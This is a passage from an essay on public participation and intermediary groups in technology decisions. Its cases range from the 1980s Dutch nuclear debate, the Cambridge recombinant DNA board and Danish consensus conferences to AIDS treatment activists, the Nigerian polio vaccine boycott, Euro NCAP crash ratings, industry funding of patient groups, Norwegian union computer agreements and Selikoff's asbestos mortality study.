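Hagendijk and Terpstra report that participants took the forms seriously and listened to one another, but were not much inclined to change their opinions. A larger problem was that the committee organised the discussion around four energy scenarios, two of which existed before it started work, and never explained publicly how it had chosen them. Many people cared most about safety, weapons and who controlled the decision, but the form left little room for these concerns. This is close to Wynne's complaint that officials decide which question matters before they ask anyone. Of the three bodies that had asked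 for the debate, the union federation ignored the prescribed format and held its own internal discussion, and the municipalities' association told the committee that it could not help run the local meetings.

In April 1981, the Dutch deputy prime minister said he would not wait for the outcome of the public debate on nuclear power, according to *1981, Brede Maatschappelijke Discussie*, part of Kernenergie in Nederland's online chronicle of Dutch nuclear policy. The chronicle also reports that in February 1983 the cabinet decided to keep the existing plants open whatever the debate concluded. A survey that June found that 60 percent of people seriously doubted that their opinions would influence policy. They were right about the existing plants, on which their input was symbolic.

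The cabinet answered the rest in January 1985. In the Dutch government's *Regeringsstandpunt met betrekking tot Eindrapport van de Maatschappelijke Discussie Energiebeleid* (1985), five ministers told parliament that they did not share the committee's central conclusion and planned at least two new nuclear plants. They argued that electricity demand would grow by at least 1 percent a year, that wind and combined heat and power could not fill the gap, and that nuclear power was considerably cheaper than coal. They also noted that the committee had not forecast demand. A government may reject advice, and this one did so publicly and in detail, which is more than many consultations achieve. But ministers had been leaning this way for years, and it is difficult to find a decision that the debate changed. The government shelved the new plants because of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986.

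Press reaction to the final report was mixed. *De BMD en de kosten van de energievoorziening* (Daey Ouwens and de Hoo, 1984) quotes one newspaper's headline, "Niet veel wijzer" (not much the wiser). The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, later took up nuclear power again but chose not to repeat the debate, which it considered too large and too expensive.

### Eight residents of Cambridge

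In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease, while others thought this far-fetched. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded hearings that summer, asked for a pause in the riskier work, and had the city manager appoint a board of residents to advise it.

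The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had eight citizen members: a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business and served as chairman, a nun who worked in hospital administration, a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer, a philosopher of science, a former city councillor and a community activist. Several had technical or medical training, but they were lay people in molecular biology, and none did recombinant DNA research. Over about four months they spent more than 100 hours in study and hearings, questioned scientists on both sides, and staged a mock trial in which opponents and supporters cross-examined each other.

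In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal guidelines required. Laboratories would have to train their staff, test their bacterial strains more thoroughly and answer to a city biohazards committee. The board wanted its rules to cover everyone doing this research in the city, while the federal guidelines bound only researchers with federal money. The council passed an ordinance along these lines the following month.

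This case passes both parts of the test more convincingly than any of the nuclear debates. The board could not have written its conditions without understanding how the experiments worked and where the federal rules fell short, and its influence can be traced from its report to the ordinance. The Swedish study circles had put in about a thousand times as many hours in total, with much less demonstrable effect. The obvious difference is that the board had a specific decision to advise on and a council waiting for its answer. Size probably mattered too, since a board of eight could cross-examine witnesses in a way that 80,000 study circle participants could not.

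Within a few years most biologists concluded that the early fears had been exaggerated, and federal officials relaxed their guidelines. The board had responded to those fears with a delay of some months and rules that the laboratories could accept. *Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), a law review article, mentions the board as one sign that a question scientists had expected to settle among themselves had become political.

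### Denmark's lay panels

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to inform public debate and advise politicians on new technologies. In 1987 the Board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and the format became famous. The Board recruits ten to sixteen volunteers of different ages, jobs and regions, at first through advertisements and later through letters to randomly chosen citizens. They spend two weekends on background reading, write their own questions and help choose the experts who will answer them. At a public conference of three or four days, they hear the experts and then write a report together. Experts may correct factual errors in the report but may not change its conclusions.

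Letting the panel control the questions addresses the weakness of the Dutch debate. Panel members also learn a good deal, judging by their reports. After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded genetic engineering of animals from a state research programme, as the panel had recommended. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it restricted the practice largely to dried spices. These are the best-known examples, though. Politicians had no duty to respond, and on many other topics the panels had little effect on the law.

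Each panel was so small that most Danes learned about it only from newspapers, if at all. The Board tried to reach more people by supporting local meetings and distributing the reports. Critics of the method think this will never be enough and that organisers should use the media to reach large audiences instead. That seems right if the aim is an informed public, but less so if the aim is to give parliament advice from people who have thought about the question.

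Other countries copied Denmark's format, usually without the link to parliament. Britain's 1994 conference on plant biotechnology had little visible effect on policy. Even in Denmark, the arrangement depended on political goodwill. Parliament ended the statutory funding of the Danish Board of Technology in 2011, and the Board continued as a private foundation. State-funded bodies that explain technology to the public can lose their funding even if they have done nothing wrong.

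### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It commissioned a scientific review, an economic study and a public debate called *GM Nation?*, which an independent steering board ran for six weeks that summer on a budget of about £500,000. The debate included about 675 public meetings, from large regional events to gatherings in village halls. Local authorities, campaign groups and other organisations hosted many of them, using a booklet and a video of arguments for and against GM crops. Roughly 20,000 people attended, and the organisers received about 37,000 feedback forms.

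In addition to the participants who had come forward themselves, the organisers recruited 77 people who had no particular involvement in the subject. The Dutch committee had left this to separate surveys. The recruits met twice in small groups, with two weeks in between to look for information.

More than half of the feedback forms came from people who never wanted GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups were much less certain at first. After two weeks they had become more worried about the risks, but also more willing to see possible benefits, such as medicines or crops for poor countries. The steering board concluded that people's concerns grow as they learn more, and that the wider public was not very different from the people who had come to the meetings.

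An independent evaluation by Tom Horlick-Jones, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues disputed the second claim. In their national survey just after the debate, 36 percent of people opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and 39 percent were neither for nor against. The survey's questions differed from those on the feedback forms, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the large undecided group was almost absent from the open meetings. The debate also reached few people who were not already interested, as about seven in ten had never heard of it. The evaluators thought the meetings were worthwhile in many ways but had too little money and time.

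The recruited groups are fairly good evidence about learning, since the organisers asked them the same questions before and after. But 77 people is a small sample, and those who agree to give up two evenings may be unusual. The participants also looked for information on their own, so it is unclear whether balanced material would have changed their views in the same direction.

In March 2004 the government rejected both a blanket ban and a blanket approval. It refused GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one GM maize with conditions, but Bayer then gave up on selling the maize. These decisions closely matched the results of farm trials, which had found the beet and rape worse for wildlife than conventional crops and the maize better. Ministers acknowledged the public's unease, but they would probably have made the same decisions if nobody had come to the meetings. Levidow (2022) lists criteria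 that researchers use to judge such exercises, including the quality of the discussion and its influence on policy, and then asks why anyone should expect a state-sponsored exercise to serve democracy. A cynic might say that *GM Nation?* bought time until the trial results came in, while a kinder reading is that it showed ministers how much opposition a careless approval would meet.

### What these histories can and cannot show

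Case histories can refute a general claim or show that something is possible. Officials in several of these countries assumed that an informed public would come to accept the technology. That did not happen in Sweden, Austria, the Netherlands or Britain, and one clear failure would have been enough to show that information does not reliably produce acceptance. The Cambridge case shows that residents without training in biology can write sensible rules for a biology laboratory.

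The national debates over nuclear power are weak evidence of what caused each outcome, because no one can observe what Sweden would have decided without its study circles. Nelkin argued in *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, written before the Dutch debate began, that the effect of protest depended mostly on a country's institutions. French opposition was as widespread as any, but opponents could not change policy through the courts, the parties or local government, and France built its reactors on schedule. She also thought that countries without their own nuclear industry, such as Austria and the Netherlands, were freer to give up nuclear power. If she was right, much of the difference between the outcomes in Austria and Sweden had nothing to do with who explained reactors to the public. The Dutch cabinet's decision in 1985 suggests that her account was also incomplete.

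People who take part in public debates may not represent the wider public. *Risk and Democratic Process* describes a water-planning programme in North Carolina in the 1970s that offered seventeen different ways to take part. More than half of the participants represented an organised interest group, and as a whole they had above-average income, education or status. In the Dutch debate, researchers partly checked for this problem by asking a representative sample of the population to weigh the same energy options. The sample broadly agreed with the volunteers, also preferring wind, saving energy and better use of natural gas. In Britain, the volunteers were much more hostile than the public, and without a survey there would have been no way to tell the two situations apart.

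Case selection is probably a bigger source of bias. People still write about Cambridge because it went well and about Zwentendorf because the result was dramatic. Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego also argued over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but hardly anyone cites them. Historians tend not to write about dull consultations that changed nothing, so the published record likely makes such exercises look more consequential than they usually are. Organisers of today's public AI panels draw on the same record.

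Participants wrote some of the accounts of these debates. Sheldon Krimsky, the philosopher who wrote one of the main accounts of the Cambridge board, sat on it. Careful accounts by outsiders can also contain errors. Hagendijk and Terpstra write that the Dutch government decided in 1985 to build ten new nuclear plants, but the cabinet's own letter refers to at least two.

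## Patient, consumer and religious groups in disputes over medicines, vaccines and cars

In the nuclear and GM debates, governments usually chose what to ask the public and could ignore the answers. Patients, parents and car buyers have more power because the other side needs their cooperation. Researchers cannot run a drug trial without volunteers, and carmakers cannot sell a car that buyers think is deadly. An intermediary that speaks for these people can get results without an official role, whether or not its facts are right.

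### AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

In the mid-1980s Americans with AIDS had almost no approved drugs to take. Some activists set up buyers' clubs, which imported unproven treatments in a legal grey area. They also campaigned against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, for stopping dying patients from taking risks they were willing to take. Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) draws partly on interviews with activists and the scientists they argued with. It describes how activists had noticed by the late 1980s that faster approval was little use if hardly any drugs were reaching the FDA. They turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials, so they had to learn how trials work.

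AIDS activists mostly learned the science by starting with the protocol (the written plan) of a trial that was recruiting patients. From there they worked back to how the drug was supposed to act, the biology of the virus, and the companies and committees that decided which drugs to test. They also went to scientific conferences and got help from sympathetic doctors. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for members of his protest group, ACT UP. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high on one treatment and didn't understand a word. After about ten readings she decided it was mainly a matter of learning the jargon.

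The activists' first efforts were not always good. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to the trial researchers, but later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute in charge of the trials, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

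Knowledge alone would probably not have got the activists a hearing. More than 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and more than 1,000 at the NIH's in 1990. The activists also persuaded researchers that they spoke for the patients the trials needed, and that these patients might refuse to enrol, or break the rules after enrolling, if they thought the terms were bad.

To get "clean" data, researchers often excluded people who were taking other drugs or had taken them in the past. Terry Sutton, who had an eye infection that threatened to blind him, could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried a different one. Some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them, so the rules were making the data less reliable. Activists knew about this from their own circles, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew that fenced sheep would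 lose condition.

Unlike the farmers, the activists found allies inside the profession. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which study uniform groups under tight control, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the variation of ordinary medical practice and try to answer the questions doctors face in it. John James, a former computer programmer who edited *AIDS Treatment News*, learned of the distinction from a book on research ethics and passed it on to his readers, so activists could argue for a position that some experts already held. Trials had mostly enrolled middle-class white men. The activists argued that admitting women, drug users and people with haemophilia was fairer, since a trial was often the only way to get a drug. They also argued, and some biostatisticians agreed, that it would show more reliably how the drug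 worked in the people who would eventually take it.

By the mid-1990s the activists had won many of these arguments. Trials had broader entry criteria and more varied participants, and more of them let people take other medicines. Activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs, and they had seats at FDA advisory meetings and on hospital ethics boards. Under a policy called parallel track, companies could also supply an unapproved drug to people who could not join a trial of it. Epstein acknowledges that some of these changes might have happened anyway, since cancer researchers had already made many of them. His interviews are good evidence of how the activists won researchers over, but they can't show whether the new trials found better treatments any sooner.

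Success strained the activists' ties with the people they represented. The committee members were mostly well-educated white men, and a divide opened between what another researcher called "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The NIH required the activists on its committees to come from all the communities that HIV affected, but gay men still dominated. Other activists resented the insiders' access to officials and worried that researchers would win them over, and these tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Saward described this gap between the picture of a group that its spokespeople present and its actual members.

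The insiders also changed their minds about placebos. In 1988 ACT UP's New York members wrote that giving a placebo to any group of seriously ill people was unethical. A few years later nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos for conditions that had no effective treatment. Some leaders had moved close to the fastidious position, because the benefits of the existing antiviral drugs were in doubt and they wanted firm answers. Some fellow activists thought the prestige of science had seduced them. Epstein found little or no evidence that they had sold out, and it seems more likely that they changed their views because of what they had learned. But members who had not read the protocols would have found it hard to tell which explanation was right.

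The AIDS activists' approach may also be difficult to copy, because gay communities already had organisations, money and many members who were doctors or scientists. Breast cancer groups borrowed from it. More than 180 of them formed a coalition in 1991, and one organiser met the staff of *AIDS Treatment News* to learn how drug approval worked. As of 1995, though, no other patient movement had engaged with trial methods in nearly as much depth.

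### The polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria

The leaders of northern Nigeria's boycott of the polio vaccine had better formal qualifications than most AIDS activists. In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician in the city of Kano and president of the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, called for a halt to vaccination. He said he had evidence that the oral vaccine contained "anti-fertility substances", and there were also rumours that it spread HIV. Imams, traditional healers and Islamic teachers repeated the warning. Ibrahim Shekarau, who had been elected governor of Kano state that April with the Council's support, defended the boycott by saying that losing up to ten children to polio was a lesser evil than leaving perhaps millions of girls infertile. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) reports that five northern states suspended the vaccine. Four resumed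 within a few months, and Kano resumed after about a year. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) counts only three states.

Several emirs, the region's traditional rulers, also objected. The Emir of Dutse asked why Nigerian children should take an oral vaccine that was not good enough for American children. His question was fair, since many countries without polio had switched to a more expensive injected vaccine because the live oral one can, very rarely, cause paralysis. But where the virus was still circulating, the oral vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused.

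Parents had reasons to believe the alarm. During a meningitis outbreak in 1996, the American drug company Pfizer had tested a new antibiotic on children in Kano, allegedly without a licence, ethical approval or informed consent, and several died. A court case over the drug trial began three months before Ahmed's call, and he cited the drug trial as a reason for it. The United States had just invaded Iraq, and Nigeria's president, a southern Christian who had called Sharia law unconstitutional, had just beaten a northern Muslim candidate. Health services were so poor that only about 4 percent of children in northern Nigeria received all their routine vaccines in 2003, yet vaccinators kept coming to the door with free drops for polio alone. In one survey, 70 percent of parents in Kano believed that the polio vaccine protected against all childhood illnesses, so it seemed to fail whenever a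 vaccinated child got malaria.

In terms of Lupia and McCubbins's model, parents thought Ahmed was knowledgeable and on their side, and they had good grounds to doubt the federal government. They found him persuasive and ended up worse informed. But religious authority does not always make a boycott work. Kenya's Catholic bishops called for one in 2015, also claiming that the polio vaccine contained oestrogen, and it failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the difference mainly to circumstances in Nigeria before the boycott there, including the Pfizer trial, a government policy of limiting families to four children, and very low use of modern health services in the north (8 percent in 2003, against 64 percent in the south). This after-the-fact explanation rests on only two cases, but it is plausible.

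Nigeria recorded 202 polio cases in 2002 and 1,143 in 2006. Nigerian strains spread across Africa and beyond, and the global polio programme spent more than $500 million responding to the outbreaks. The boycott probably did not cause the whole rise, since routine vaccination in the north was weak anyway and the 2006 figure came two years after Kano resumed polio vaccination.

The federal government first tried to settle the dispute by setting up a committee to test the vaccine, but it left out Ahmed's Council. It later added prominent Muslims, though still nobody from the Council, and Ahmed dismissed results from "interested parties like UNICEF". Federal, religious and Kano state teams then ran separate tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia. The federal government declared the vaccine safe. But Haruna Kaita, dean of pharmaceutical sciences at Ahmadu Bello University, had led the testing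 in India, and he reported traces of oestrogen and called the vaccine fake. The polio programme replied that the traces came from impurities in the water used for the tests, and that even the amount Kaita claimed would have been harmless.

Religious and traditional leaders did much more to end the boycott. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference backed the vaccine in October 2003, and religious networks issued fatwas in favour of it. The Sultan of Sokoto, the highest-ranking traditional and spiritual leader in the north, refused to comment at first. After polio officials met him, he declared the vaccine safe in March 2004 and led vaccination drives. David Heymann of the World Health Organization, which normally dealt only with national governments, contacted Shekarau directly. Nigerian politicians also got permission to buy vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, so the governor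 could restart vaccination without seeming to give in. Shekarau eventually had his daughter vaccinated in public, which was a much stronger signal than a statement because few fathers would do that if they still believed the rumour.

Trials in which clergy or barbers deliver health messages rely on the same kind of trust, but under controlled conditions. In Nigeria, the agreement of leaders didn't end the doubts. Ahmed and Kaita were never persuaded, and *Implications of conflict on vaccination in the Sahel region* describes how the armed group Boko Haram kept spreading the same rumours.

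### Turning crash tests into stars

Until 1997 a new car in Europe had to meet only basic legal crash requirements. Makers ran their own tests but did not publish the results, so buyers could not compare the safety of different cars. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) aimed to make that comparison possible. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, Euro NCAP's backers included the FIA (an international federation of motoring organisations), an international body that tests products for consumer groups, and the British and Swedish governments.

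Euro NCAP's testers drove cars into a deformable barrier and, in a separate test, rammed a trolley carrying another barrier into the driver's door at 30 mph. They combined the results into an occupant protection rating of up to four stars. Pedestrian protection had its own rating, from laboratory tests of the bonnet and bumper. On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP published results for seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one. In the Rover's test, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar. Rover stopped selling the car within months, and What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* says it did so because the results had put so many people off. The design dated from 1980, so Rover might have dropped it soon anyway.

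Carmakers attacked the tests as unfair, saying that no car could ever earn four stars and, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), that cars would have to be built "like battering rams" to pass. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Five months is too short to redesign a car, so the Volvo's rating shows that the makers were wrong about what was possible, not that the tests had already changed cars. Later, once many cars were reaching four stars, Euro NCAP changed the scoring, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car with five. Makers began to advertise their stars. By 2017 about nine in ten cars sold in Europe had a rating, and CarSession lists airbags, seatbelt reminders and electronic stability control among the features that had gone from optional or non-existent to standard on most of them.

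It is harder to say how many lives the star ratings saved, partly because the EU also made front and side crash tests compulsory for new models in 1998. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer in collisions between cars than those with two stars or no rating, though some of that gap may come from newer and heavier cars getting better ratings. eDriving's *Euro NCAP crash tests helped save more than 78,000 lives since 1997* repeats an estimate from Euro NCAP's own anniversary publicity.

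Euro NCAP's stars are a nearly ideal cue, because a buyer can use them in seconds and any competent laboratory can repeat the test. But they depend on people having something to buy. No car in the first round scored more than two stars for pedestrian protection, according to Mynewsdesk. Buyers have little selfish reason to pay for a softer bonnet, and pedestrians have no part in the sale. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a single overall rating, so a maker could no longer advertise five stars while neglecting it.

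### Consumer Reports and the infant car seats

A bad crash test can mislead parents. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* accepts no advertising and earns most of its money from readers. In 2007 it examined infant car seats, which by law had to withstand a frontal crash at 30 mph. The government rated cars at higher speeds, 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side, and the magazine reasonably wanted to know how the seats would do in crashes like those.

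On 4 January the magazine announced that ten of the 12 seats it had tested gave poor protection. One test threw a dummy 30 feet across the laboratory. According to KPBS (2007), the article ran the headline "What if this Were Your Child?" below photographs of a seat coming apart. That evening, more than 100 worried parents called the hotline of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, according to the Bangor Daily News. The magazine did remind parents that any seat was better than none.

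The regulator then repeated the tests, and CBS News reported that the seats stayed in their bases at the speed the magazine claimed to have used. Claims Journal's *Even Consumer Reports Fallible As Retraction on Car Seats Shows* (2007) put the actual speed of the magazine's side-impact tests at close to 70 mph. Consumer Reports (2007) said it received the regulator's information on a Tuesday night and Wednesday morning. It withdrew the article that Thursday, 18 January, two weeks after publishing it.

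The magazine then apologised in letters and emails to nearly six million subscribers and hired a former research director at the regulator and a former president of the insurance industry's crash-test institute to investigate the error. It announced their findings in March, in a statement carried by The Auto Channel as *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007). The magazine had designed its side-impact test without much outside advice, partly because it limited contact with government and industry to protect its independence. Readers trusted it partly because of that policy, but the policy had also kept away the people most likely to notice the mistake.

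*Consumer Reports* promised to consult academic, government and industry experts on major new tests, to say when it had used an outside laboratory, and to look harder at results that didn't fit real-world data. It also withdrew its demand that the government recall one of the seats, and stopped side-impact testing until experts agreed on how to do it. In 2014 it introduced a 35 mph test for infant seats, after studying research on children's injuries and consulting safety specialists (Consumer Reports, 2014).

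The magazine's correction was quick, public and embarrassing, which is about as good as an intermediary could make. But the magazine found the error only because a regulator had a laboratory and a reason to check. The correction also left open a question about the magazine's frontal test. Seven of the seats had failed that test too, and the regulator had no complaint about how the magazine ran it, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that no seat came off its base when the regulator repeated the test.

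### Why some groups corrected themselves

Neither formal expertise nor trust explains which of these groups were right. Ahmed was a physician and Kaita a dean of pharmaceutical sciences, while Harrington wrote film scripts. Parents in Kano trusted their leaders, and American parents trusted *Consumer Reports* enough to call a government hotline the same evening. Both episodes support the prediction that trusted groups influence people whether or not the groups are right.

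A better explanation is how each group responded when outsiders checked its claims. AIDS activists argued with researchers for years and dropped their objection to placebos. *Consumer Reports* took about a day to accept that its tests were in doubt. In Kano, each side chose its own laboratory and believed its own results. The federal government was partly to blame for that, because it had kept the main critics off its committee. Kaita thought officials had treated a scientific question as a religious and political one. Including the Council from the start might not have changed Ahmed's mind, but it would have made the results harder for him to dismiss.

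The groups also differed in who would be harmed by a mistake. Many AIDS activists had HIV themselves and would take whatever drugs the trials approved. *Consumer Reports* could lose subscribers. Shekarau risked little with his warning, since it pleased the Council that had helped elect him and annoyed a president he opposed. The children who caught polio suffered for his error. This fits the idea that warnings are more reliable when the people giving them have something to lose, although four famous cases are a small sample, and the people of Kano may have suffered harm in 1996 that shaped what followed.

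### Patient groups and industry money

*Consumer Reports* had cut itself off from expert advice in trying to stay independent, but patient groups more often have too little independence. McCoy, Carniol and colleagues (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations*, examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 of the largest US patient groups, all with revenues of at least $7.5 million a year. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and the true share is probably higher, because 13 of the remaining 18 groups gave no information about their donors. Of the 59 groups that published the size of donations, 23 received $1 million or more a year from industry. Of all 104 groups, 36 percent had a current industry executive on their board, and only 12 percent published a policy on conflicts of interest between the organisation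 and its donors.

Smaller groups take the money almost as often. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) describes a survey of 439 randomly selected groups, 289 of which responded. Their median revenue was about $300,000 a year. Two-thirds received industry funding, and of those, 12 percent got more than half their income from it. Only 8 percent of the leaders said they felt pressure to conform to donors' interests, though people are not good at noticing or admitting such pressure.

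It is much less certain whether the money changes what groups say. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies, of which only four looked at the connection between funding and groups' positions or information. One of these concerned a US guideline meant to reduce harm from opioid painkillers. Fifteen of 17 groups without money from opioid makers supported the guideline, compared with four of nine groups with such money. All six funded groups favoured a European proposal to let companies give patients more information about medicines, while none of the five unfunded groups did, but funded and unfunded groups differed little on two related questions about advertising.

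The other two studies are weaker evidence. One found that 75 percent of the groups opposing a plan to cut Medicare's drug costs had industry funding, but that is about the share one would expect among US patient groups in general. The other found that funded groups' websites included an average of 3.7 of 17 items about the harms of breast screening, compared with 10 for unfunded groups. With only 16 groups, the difference could be chance. Fabbri and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on positions as very low and pointed out that companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them.

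The best evidence on whether donations change the positions groups take comes from outside medicine. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied comments that companies and non-profits sent to US federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. As they explained in ProMarket, they compared the same non-profit in years when it had recently received a donation from a particular company and years when it had not, which rules out a long-standing shared ideology as the explanation. After a donation, the non-profit's comments were more similar to the company's. Regulators' discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments when its recent grantees had commented too. Companies could have timed their gifts to reach groups that were about to comment anyway. Still, the pattern makes it fairly likely that money changes at least some positions, which is a good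 reason to examine AI companies' grants to intermediaries in the same way.

A single case usually can't show whether industry money shaped a group's position. In 2020 the Alzheimer's Association wrote to the FDA in support of aducanumab, a disputed new drug, without mentioning that it had received at least $1.4 million from the drug's makers since 2018. *A review of public comments*, a study of responses to a later Medicare decision on such treatments, notes that the Association denied undue influence. The Association reported revenue of more than $432 million in 2023, so the makers' money was a tiny share of its income, and a group for people with an incurable disease might well have supported the drug without it. Some umbrella bodies depend much more on industry, which supplied 98 percent of the funding of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations in 2022, according to *Commercial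 influences on patient and public involvement*.

Some people in the committee seats that patients fought for are also active in industry-funded groups. The FDA has appointed patient representatives to its drug advisory committees since 1991, and the law also requires a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in a group with pharmaceutical funding, and at 11 percent the group received money from the company whose drug was under review. Many of these ties were not disclosed at the meetings. Patient and consumer representatives hold only a few of the votes, but most votes are not unanimous, so one of them could tip a close decision. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test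 whether that had happened.

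## Unions and dangerous or new technology at work

Unions rely far less on industry donations than patient groups do, but their members earn their wages from the companies whose machines and materials may harm them. Members therefore see workplace hazards firsthand, and their union may have a legal right to ask about them, but it also has a strong reason not to shut down the source.

### Norwegian metalworkers and the computer

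In the late 1960s Norwegian factories were installing numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions instead of a worker's hand. Local branches of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union asked their head office what the machines would mean for them, but the head office didn't know. Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center and co-designer of the programming language Simula, had been lecturing at the union movement's school since 1967. He worried that only employers would benefit from tools like his. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) recounts that he suggested the union apply for public research money, so that workers could know at least as much about the new systems as their employers did.

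The committee handling the application met on the premises of the industry's employers' association, which tried to move the project to an institute it preferred. The union refused, and work began at the Computing Center in January 1971. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major Norwegian research project that a union carried out without employers taking part.

The researchers first wrote papers on the planning and control systems that factories were about to adopt, but Nygaard noticed that the union representatives from the four participating companies did not know how to use the papers. That autumn the steering committee decided that a report would now count as a result only if it led the union, nationally or locally, to act in a way that gave members more influence over computer systems. The researchers then wrote a textbook for trade unionists, and from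 the summer of 1972 the branches used it to investigate their own workplaces, with help from outside experts. The branch at an arms factory in Kongsberg evaluated a new control system, and the one at a bicycle factory examined plans for a new production building. About 120 people had contributed to the project's eight reports when it ended in 1973.

In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and the local union asked Nygaard for help. The resulting agreement, which Elgsaas and Hegna call the first of its kind in the world, gave workers a right to information about data systems and a part in designing, introducing and using them. The national confederations of unions and employers signed a similar framework in 1975. It let workers elect a data steward, a shop steward who specialised in computer systems and could see their documentation. The Working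 Environment Act of 1977 extended the main rights to every enterprise in Norway. Employers had to keep workers informed about planning systems, train them to understand the systems, and let them take part in the design.

Norwegian workplaces had many union representatives who could use these rights. The 1982 national agreement signed by LO (1982), the union confederation, let a workplace with 501 to 750 workers elect ten shop stewards, one of whom could look after training and union information. The unions also had allies in government. The Labour Party was in power when ministries drafted the act, and the member of parliament who led its passage had been a metalworkers' leader at a shipyard. Elgsaas and Hegna give the unions and the act much of the credit for the mostly peaceful arrival of computers in Norway. Their view is more an informed opinion than a finding, because Elgsaas sat on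 the project's steering committee and they do not compare Norway with a country that lacked such rights.

The rights remained after the project ended. The 2005 act that replaced the 1977 one repeats the clause on planning systems almost word for word. LO and NHO's *Basic Agreement 2018* (2018), which forms the first part of every collective agreement between the two confederations' members, still has a supplement on computer systems. But stewards seem to use these rights much less than they once did. In the 1970s firms often wrote their own software, so stewards could take part in its design. Later, firms mostly bought finished packages, and a steward could do little to change a system that a foreign vendor had already sold to many other companies. Fafo (2026), a Norwegian labour research institute, surveyed and interviewed stewards in the metalworkers' successor union and two others. It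 expects the effects of coming reorganisations to depend largely on how well employers and unions cooperate locally.

Scandinavian researchers developed the union projects into participatory design, an approach in which the people who will use a system help to design it. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) want to revive this approach for AI. But they concede that no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models, so they concentrate on systems that people build on top of those models. The data stewards ran into much the same limit.

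### The insulators' death records

Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, wanted to know whether asbestos caused cancer in people who worked with it only some of the time. British evidence from the 1950s already pointed to lung cancer among heavily exposed factory workers, but sceptics replied that pathologists tend to do autopsies on unusual cases. To answer them, Selikoff needed a complete list of workers and had to find out what happened to each one. The insulators' union had such a list and kept accurate employment records. Its members, who fitted insulation to pipes and boilers, rarely left the trade.

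Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964), in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, listed everyone who belonged to the union's New York and Newark branches at the end of 1942 or joined in the next 20 years. They analysed the 632 men on the 1942 list because asbestos cancers seldom appear until 20 years after first exposure. The union's health and welfare fund supplied the date and place of each death, and the researchers obtained all but one of the death certificates. By the end of 1962, 255 of the men had died, compared with 203.5 expected among white American men of the same ages. Cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lung) had killed 45, compared with 6.6 expected.

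Smoking was an obvious alternative explanation for the lung cancer deaths, and the researchers did not know how much the dead men had smoked. They calculated that if all of them had smoked at least a pack a day, their lung cancer death rate would have been about 3.4 times the national rate, but it was 6.8 times. They also interviewed 320 of the 377 survivors and found that a substantial proportion had never smoked cigarettes regularly.

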